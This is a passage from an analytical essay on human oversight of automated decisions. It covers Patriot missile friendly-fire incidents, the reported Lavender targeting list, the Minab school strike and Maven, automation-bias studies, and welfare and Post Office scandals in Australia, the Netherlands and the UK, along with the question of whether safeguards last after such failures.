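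Much of this was known before the war. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem or told the people who designed the training. The IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that its problems had never been permanently fixed. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. An Army investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

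These warnings were about specific defects, so they count against the knowledge version of the restraint view, although it's unclear how far up the Army they went. They count even more against the testing version, since the tests found the problem and the Army went ahead without dealing with it. The Army also had a strong selfish reason to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it had not substantially lengthened training, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they hadn't practiced.

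### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza to kill. The article, by Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Progressive Hub's reprint, *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, does not name the officers.

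By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for other people who shared them. It scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a group's armed wing, as Fortune (2024) also reported. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it added people to the target list, which reportedly held 37,000 people at its longest.

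The officers said that the army checked several hundred of the names by hand, found about 90% correct, and then approved general use of the list. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the article's claim that reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp". Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. They did not have to look at the intelligence behind the score.

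If all this is true, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there even by the army's own standard. These are numbers of people listed, not people killed. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. More reviewers would not have helped much, because the check could catch women Lavender had wrongly marked, but not men.

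The Israeli army denied the central claim. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the army's statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The army described its information systems as tools that help analysts gather and compare intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, adds that the army "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

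The scores, the length of the list, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds all come from what unnamed officers told +972. UPI (2024) says The Guardian confirmed the report, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with that newspaper, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The army's denial is on the record, but the army has not published any test results or review log that would settle the matter.

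*The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book whose author turned out to head a leading Israeli intelligence unit, proposes using a machine to overcome what it calls a "human bottleneck" in finding targets and deciding whether to approve them. The book shows that a senior officer regarded human approval partly as a delay to remove, though it doesn't prove that the army built such a machine or used it as +972 says.

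The army's account of the review describes what its rules require, and the officers' account describes what people did during the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if the army required independent examination but reviewers were under too much pressure to carry it out.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but several news organizations have quoted US officials who confirm it.

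US forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It could also propose which unit should attack a target, from what direction and with which weapon. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

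The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and a 2018 image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the site as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

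Accounts of why nobody caught the error differ, and most rely on unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said military staff fed the old record into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory records, although it's not clear why. CNN's sources put more weight on a human decision, saying that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

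Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who reject the focus on AI. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless someone compared old and new satellite images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision. That is probably right, but it doesn't establish what the person saw or how long they looked at it.

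Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that look for inconsistencies in the records behind a target. Adding them doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned, since software can work as designed and still lack a useful check. But if some users thought Maven was checking the records, and Palantir thought that was the government's job, both may have relied on a check that nobody was doing.

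The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

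A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. The finding concerns what US forces should have done and does not settle how much Maven contributed. It is well established that the record was outdated, but over-reliance on AI remains an allegation by officials who have seen an unpublished inquiry, and the Pentagon has not published its evidence.

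### How long a reviewer has

The average time available to review a target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the length of their shift, divided by the number of targets. If 1,000 targets need review in a day and each reviewer works 12 hours without a break, 20 reviewers would have about 14 minutes per target, and 10 would have about seven. If two reviewers had to check each target separately, these times would halve.

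Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each. At the average of about 400 targets a day over the rest of the first month, that person would have had less than two minutes for each.

The calculation shows how quickly review becomes a formality when software speeds up the production of targets but nobody adds reviewers. Seven minutes might be enough to find the school on an online map, but it would not be enough to compare years of satellite images. The figure is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on Minab, because planners can prepare an opening attack well in advance, other staff also check targets, and nobody from the civilian harm teams reviewed the school before the launch.

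The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The added AI could help, because software can compare thousands of images faster than people can, but the problem could recur if reviewers trust the second program as readily as some apparently trusted the first.

### Experiments on automation bias

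Reviewers also make mistakes in the laboratory, without the danger of combat. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

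When the aid did not flag a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, against 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. The gauges showed everything the students needed to avoid these errors, but the students with the aid had stopped checking them as carefully.

Experts do better, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists had years of relevant training and could see the original image,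 whereas a reviewer who sees only a summary has less information for judging a suggestion.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to the Patriot's in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public making decisions with no real consequences, so the results may not apply directly to soldiers. Still, the results suggest that a short course could make reviewers worse at their job by giving them confidence in the system without teaching them when it fails.

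But better training can't solve the whole problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the design of a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### Ben Green's review of oversight policies

If people are unreliable reviewers, a law that requires human review may do less than lawmakers expect. Ben Green examined this problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer. Others require that an official have discretion to overrule the computer, or that human involvement be "meaningful".

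Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask. They are poor at judging an algorithm's accuracy and at telling which of its outputs to reject. When they overrule the algorithm, they often make the result less accurate or introduce their own biases.

Green's second objection is that the policies can do harm. An agency may get permission to use a doubtful algorithm because an official will supervise it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. The Army board's proposal to reprimand the officer in the F-18 case fits this pattern, since the Army had supplied both the automatic mode and the inadequate training. A reviewer who can't catch errors may therefore be worse than no reviewer if the promise of review persuades people to accept the system.

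Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then have a chance to review and reject the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people from decisions. Armies could not publish everything, but they could collect the evidence, for example by putting known errors into a reviewer's queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewer catches. The 41 policies concern civilian government, so applying Green's argument to weapons extends it, though the human weaknesses are the same.

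### When a person makes the decision worse

Defenders of automation point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces this and other military accidents partly to how armed forces buy and develop software, so the crew may not deserve all the blame. But a person who trusted the computer's reading would have made a better decision.

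Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. If an army knew that its system was more accurate than its officers, it could reasonably doubt that requiring their approval would save lives.

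Public evidence is weak that AI targeting is more accurate and kills fewer civilians, as its supporters expect. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's image recognition spotted a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, so better detection can lead to more attacks on the wrong people.

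Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, also found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced. The rise may have had other causes, such as changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterwards. Without such checks, no one can show whether the machine or the person makes fewer mistakes.

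Speed is a stronger argument for automation. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that working out how to hit an incoming missile requires rapid calculations that suit a computer. Hawley, despite his criticism of the Patriot, thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against many missiles at once, because people would be overwhelmed or would distrust the system when they needed to let it act. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission before firing. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, since permission could come too late to stop a missile. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction did no harm.

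This defense does not easily apply to Lavender or Maven. A ballistic missile leaves minutes to respond, whereas a building that has stood for years will usually still be there the next day. Commanders may want to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy can react, but they choose that speed when they plan the attack. They could prepare fewer targets or start checking them sooner.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

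The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether or not they use AI. Few binding rules govern how much of the decision a machine may make. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover other weapons.

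The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but does not require a person to approve every target. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility allows for missile defense but makes the rule hard to enforce. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined and officials could claim to meet by putting someone at the controls. Limits on autonomous weapons were also part of Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

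After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

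The drafters will have to decide which systems the rules cover. Many proposals define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Patriot in automatic mode would probably meet that definition. Lavender, as +972 describes it, would not, because an officer spent 20 seconds approving each name.

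## Whether safeguards last and spread after a failure

Learning by trial and error requires that a repair outlast the public anger that produced it, and that other organizations copy it before they suffer the same failure. The US Army added checks after its Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003, but 14 years later it still had not substantially lengthened its crews' training. Australia, the Netherlands and the UK have each had a national scandal over a computer system that wrongly accused people, and their responses are a good test of whether such lessons last.

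### Australia's penalties for job seekers

Australian job seekers must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks to receive income support. Since 2018, people who repeatedly fail to do this have collected demerits under a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. They can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payment cancelled, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

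Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment of anyone in this position who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But the software wasn't changed, so it still canceled the payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, and nobody considered the person's circumstances.

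The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled before the department in charge paused the cancellations in July 2024. The error affected about 36 people a month, whereas Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. This smaller scale may be part of the reason the agencies' quality checks missed it.

In 2022, Parliament had ordered another safeguard by requiring the head of the employment department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, transparency and bias in digital job services. The department was still drafting it when the Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023 and recommended rules for the whole government. The department then put its own rules on hold so that they would be consistent with the government's. A recommendation meant to prevent another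 Robodebt therefore delayed a protection the law already required. The Ombudsman thought the department should have issued its rules and revised them later if necessary.

In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte, which had reviewed the computer system, could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. By then the department had paused more of the penalties. In August 2026 its secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the penalties would return in stages. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, two resumed on 26 October. One cancels the payments of people who don't reconnect with job services within four weeks, and the other suspends the payments of people who refuse suitable work. The penalty that the Ombudsman found unlawful remains paused until the department adds more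 human decision-making, which it expects to do in early 2027.

Some of this supports the correction version of the restraint view. The department stopped the cancellations for more than two years and made the restart conditional on testing. But it restarted the two penalties before finalizing the Digital Protections Framework, which was still a draft more than four years after Parliament ordered it.

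In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and four other groups objected that the department had not shown the system was now lawful. They said that more than 80,000 payments were canceled under the returning rules in the year before the pause, and that automated suspensions had continued throughout. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments canceled illegally. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 covers a single provision, so the two figures probably measure different things.

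### Aged care and disability support

Since late 2025 an automated tool has also set the level of home support that older Australians receive. An assessor examines the person and enters the results, and the tool calculates the funding. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, explains in her policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that neither the assessor nor a reviewer could override the result. A review could take 90 days, and the reviewer could only reassess the person and enter the new results into the same tool. If the formula gave too little weight to dementia, for example, even an accurate second assessment would lead to the same mistake.

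Reviewers in the Lavender case could reportedly have rejected a name but seldom had time to find a reason. In aged care, experienced assessors thought some results were plainly wrong but had no power to change them. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports complaints that people's support fell as their health declined, though these don't establish how often the results were wrong. A fixed formula keeps funding from depending on which assessor visits, but that doesn't justify forbidding corrections.

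Kate Chaney MP says on her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate revolt forced the government to allow corrections, but only in aged care and only where a result is "clearly incorrect". If so, the safeguard came after the harm, as it had with Robodebt, and did not extend to the next program.

That program may be the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. Chaney's paper expected the scheme to adopt a similar tool, and warned that even a tribunal could only order a new assessment and another run of the tool. In August 2026, Parliament passed a bill changing the scheme. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) claims that the bill gives decisions to a computer program and removes the right of appeal. The article is openly hostile to the bill, though it acknowledges denials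 about the automation. The system is still being introduced, so a second Robodebt is only a fear for now.

### The government's plan and Kate Chaney's bill

The royal commission had recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. Chaney says the government accepted both recommendations, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* quotes it as committing only to "considering" such a body. A public consultation ended in January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department was still considering a framework in August, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

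On 20 July 2026, the Australian government included a framework for federal agencies in a list of AI safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that the industry minister promised transparency and a clear code of practice across the public service. This promise to write rules does not yet require an agency to test a program, explain a decision or let an official overrule a computer.

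Chaney introduced a much more specific bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks parliament, lists its main requirements:

- Agencies could not automate unlawfully, and with some exceptions could not automate judgments that the law leaves to an official's discretion.
- They would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision.
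- They would have to tell people that an automated decision affected them and give a meaningful explanation.
- In high-risk uses, a person would have to be able to override the result, and people would keep their existing rights of review.
- A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman could review and audit them.

The rule on discretion describes almost exactly what went wrong with the job seekers' penalties, and the rule on overrides would have covered the aged care tool if the law classed it as high-risk. The ban on unlawful automation would add less, because Robodebt was already unlawful. Parliament gave job seekers two legal protections in 2022, and the department failed to deliver either. The Ombudsman's power to audit systems may therefore matter more than the new duties, although a Robodebt official misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

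The bill was still before parliament, and its prospects look poor. Four of the five other bills that OPAX lists under Chaney's name have dropped off parliament's agenda.

Some smaller changes have taken hold. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that a computer needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. From 10 December 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act must also describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains.

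The Australian government's policy on its own use of AI, updated in December 2025, requires impact assessments and named officials accountable for each use. But Chaney's paper points out that the policy doesn't cover programs that only follow fixed rules, so it would not have applied to Robodebt.

### The Dutch student grant algorithm

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used an algorithm to look for students who were only pretending to have moved out. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, published in November 2024, the algorithm scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Vocational students automatically counted as a higher risk than university students. Officials then used further criteria,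 such as the size of the home, to choose whom to investigate. Investigators could visit unannounced or question the neighbors. A student who failed the check had to repay the extra money and could be fined.

Unlike the tax office's model, the algorithm did not use citizenship. But all three of its criteria correlated with ethnic background, so it gave high scores more often to students whose families came from outside Europe. Its developers relied on experience and "common sense" and never tested whether it worked. DUO employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias over the years, but DUO did not investigate them properly.

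DUO kept using its algorithm for more than two years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the cabinet. The scandal was a strong warning to other agencies, but it did not lead DUO to check its own system, which also picked out people for fraud investigations.

The government responded much better once the problem was discovered. The education minister halted the algorithm in June 2023, when journalists reported signs of discrimination, and commissioned outside research. The government apologized in March 2024 after the research confirmed the bias. That November, it announced that it would reverse every decision based on the algorithm and repay the students, so they did not have to prove their cases one by one. The announcement came 17 months after the algorithm was halted, whereas parents in the childcare scandal were still having their claims assessed years later.

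The Dutch government seems to have learned to make amends faster than it learned to prevent the problem. The minister planned to redevelop and reintroduce risk-based checks. Amnesty wants the law to forbid such profiling unless an agency can show that it isn't discriminatory. It also notes that an algorithm this simple may fall outside the EU's AI Act, the same gap as in Australia's AI policy.

### Horizon and the rule on computer evidence

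England abolished a safeguard on computer evidence just before people needed it. Under a 1984 law, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing the rule because it thought the rule was impractical for large networks and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people typed in. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't.

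The Post Office was then installing Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were contractually responsible for losses they caused. In one later case, at Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen froze while an employee was recording a transfer of £8,000. The software recorded it four times, leaving a false shortfall of £24,000. This error was easy to recognize, but often sub-postmasters saw only that the branch had less cash than Horizon showed.

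Many subpostmasters paid the difference from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong to keep their branches open, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office, which had demanded the money, investigated and prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself.

A defendant needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption that Horizon worked, and most of that evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Courts sometimes refused requests for these records because the defendant could not say what was wrong with the software. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems it knew about, and told some sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble.

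The old rule might not have prevented the subpostmasters' convictions. Even without it, Fujitsu employees gave statements supporting Horizon, and one of them could presumably have certified that the system was working. The Post Office also broke disclosure duties that the repeal had left in place. Still, the old rule would have required the prosecution to prove that Horizon was reliable, and it would have given the defense a reason to ask how Fujitsu knew that.

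A group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, won in the High Court in 2019, ten years after the magazine *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories. The judge found that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, but most of the others stood until Parliament overturned them together in May 2024, a few months after a television drama drew wide public attention to the scandal.

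Reform of the evidence rule has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption only in January 2025, and that call for evidence did not itself change the rule courts apply. In July 2025, the public inquiry published the first volume of its report, on the harm to victims and their compensation, and left the causes of the scandal to a later volume. On automated decisions more generally, UK law has become more permissive. Data protection law used to prohibit significant decisions made wholly by computer, with narrow exceptions. Since February 2026 it has generally allowed them, with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

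### Why some lessons lasted

The trading halts introduced after the 2010 flash crash still operate, and Boeing had to change MCAS on every 737 MAX. The lessons of Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon have spread much less.

The right to sue doesn't explain this difference well. Robodebt's victims and the sub-postmasters both won in court, ending income averaging in Australia and exposing Horizon's faults. But a judgment settles a particular dispute, so the ruling against Robodebt did not oblige other departments to inspect their own programs. Lawsuits also depend on victims who can afford them, and much of the £57.75 million that the Post Office paid to settle the 2019 case went to the claimants' legal costs.

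Unlike passengers in a plane crash, the sub-postmasters and welfare recipients harmed by these systems appeared to be at fault. Horizon's errors looked like theft and Robodebt's looked like undeclared income, so each new error could pass for another successful detection. The errors appeared immediately, but the organizations took years to admit them. Poverty may explain why governments ignored job seekers, but it does not readily explain the treatment of sub-postmasters, who were often respected shopkeepers and waited even longer for justice.

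A regulator with power over a whole sector helps safeguards spread, because it can impose them on organizations that have not yet failed. The SEC could approve price bands for every US stock exchange, whereas Australia's Ombudsman can investigate any federal agency but mostly makes recommendations. Broad authority does little to protect the next victims if the regulator waits for a scandal before investigating. The Dutch data protection authority covers every agency, but its report on DUO's algorithm came out more than a year after the minister had halted the algorithm. Central authority can also spread a mistake, as the repeal of the evidence rule did in every criminal court in England and Wales at once.

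These conditions tend to occur together, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. The cost of the safeguard may matter as much as any of them. Exchanges wanted trading halts, but a government that lets officials override an aged care formula will probably spend more on care, and one that checks each debt by hand will collect fewer debts, so the government loses the savings that made automation attractive.

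## Whether the known failures are representative

Robodebt, Horizon and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong. A program that works for 20 years, or that an agency rejects at the proposal stage, rarely gets a public inquiry. A list of scandals, however long, therefore can't show how common recklessness is.

Suppose organizations run 1,000 high-stakes systems, of which 50 lack adequate safeguards. Over some period, 10% of those 50 fail publicly, compared with 0.1% of the other 950. The public then hears of about five failures of unguarded systems and about one failure of a guarded system. Unguarded systems account for about five in six known failures but only 5% of all systems, so anyone judging by the news would wrongly conclude that most systems lack adequate safeguards.

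But the news would be the same if many more of the 1,000 systems, say 250, lacked safeguards and only 2% of those failed in public. The public would again hear about five failures of unguarded systems and about one of a guarded system. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look for systems that stayed out of the news, including those that organizations decided not to use.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

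In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

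Amsterdam first ran its model on about a year of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the applications it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, a gap the city treated as unfair. By another common measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch citizens. Of the applicants it flagged, 39.6% of those with Dutch citizenship did not need investigating, compared with 33.3% of those without it. Whether the model passed therefore depended partly on which measure of fairness the city chose.

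After the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In 2023 they tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the old process had, was no better at finding errors, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. It may have flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The two accounts disagree on whether caseworkers also screened the applications in the trial, so the comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the comparison between groups.

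Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

The testing version of the restraint view predicts this outcome. A bad result at one step prevented the next, whereas Robodebt went ahead despite a bad result. The live trial also revealed problems that the earlier test had missed.

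Amsterdam stopped before it did much harm, though some of the 1,600 applicants probably went through needless investigations. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had asked the city to end the project, but the city went ahead. Harm elsewhere also did much to make Amsterdam cautious. Officials had watched the childcare benefits scandal bring down the cabinet, and Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a biased pilot. The city had previously used a cruder scorecard that counted education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

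After Amsterdam abandoned the model, it returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the process was still unfair.

### British councils and other canceled systems

British councils dropped their benefit algorithms with much less publicity. Many had used risk-based verification, which sorts claims into low, medium and high risk so that staff can check the riskiest more closely. By 2020 about 20 councils had stopped using such a system, according to The Guardian's *Councils scrapping use of algorithms in benefit and welfare decisions*.

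In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) describe the reasons some councils gave. Bristol used the method for six years before concluding that it saved little work and found very few frauds. North Tyneside's system delayed claims by marking low-risk ones as high-risk, and staff usually could not find out why. Harrow mentioned the introduction of Universal Credit, a national benefit that took over the simpler claims and left the council with complicated ones.

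These councils acted after putting the systems into use, and mostly because the systems weren't worth having. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that error-prone automation will not make business sense. It is less reassuring about systems that save their owners money by wronging other people. Robodebt wronged people, and officials expected it to save money.

Redden and colleagues also searched for government systems that officials had paused or canceled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 cases. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums that they classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. Of the other 43 systems, governments stopped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. A government review or legal challenge helped end 18 of those 31.

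Nearly three quarters of the 43 cancellations came after deployment, which fits the correction version of the restraint view better than the testing version. The true share is probably lower, because proposals rejected in meetings leave little evidence for researchers to find. But Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces may have tried facial recognition before the supposedly pre-emptive bans.

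Some governments did test their systems patiently. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg spent four years trying a program that predicted burglaries, commissioned an independent evaluation, and dropped the program when the results were disappointing. Booth (2025) reports in *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* that the British government has abandoned at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. The Guardian learned of them through freedom of information requests, so even restraint that might reflect well on a government can stay hidden.

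### Human control of nuclear launch

No government is known to have given a computer sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep this decision. Neither country was about to hand it over at the time, according to the White House national security adviser quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The US Congress has also made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that humans act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the Trump administration reaffirmed this policy in May 2026.

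This restraint came before any disaster, and it has survived decades of intense rivalry. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it.

The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, shows why the definition matters. The Soviet Union tested it in 1984 as a way to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. The leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch the surviving missiles. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered leaving out the officers and decided against it.

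Perimeter therefore counts as restraint if the test is whether a person would have made the final decision. But its officers would have been cut off from their superiors and had little information besides the system's readings, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Nobody knows whether Perimeter's officers would have questioned a false alarm.

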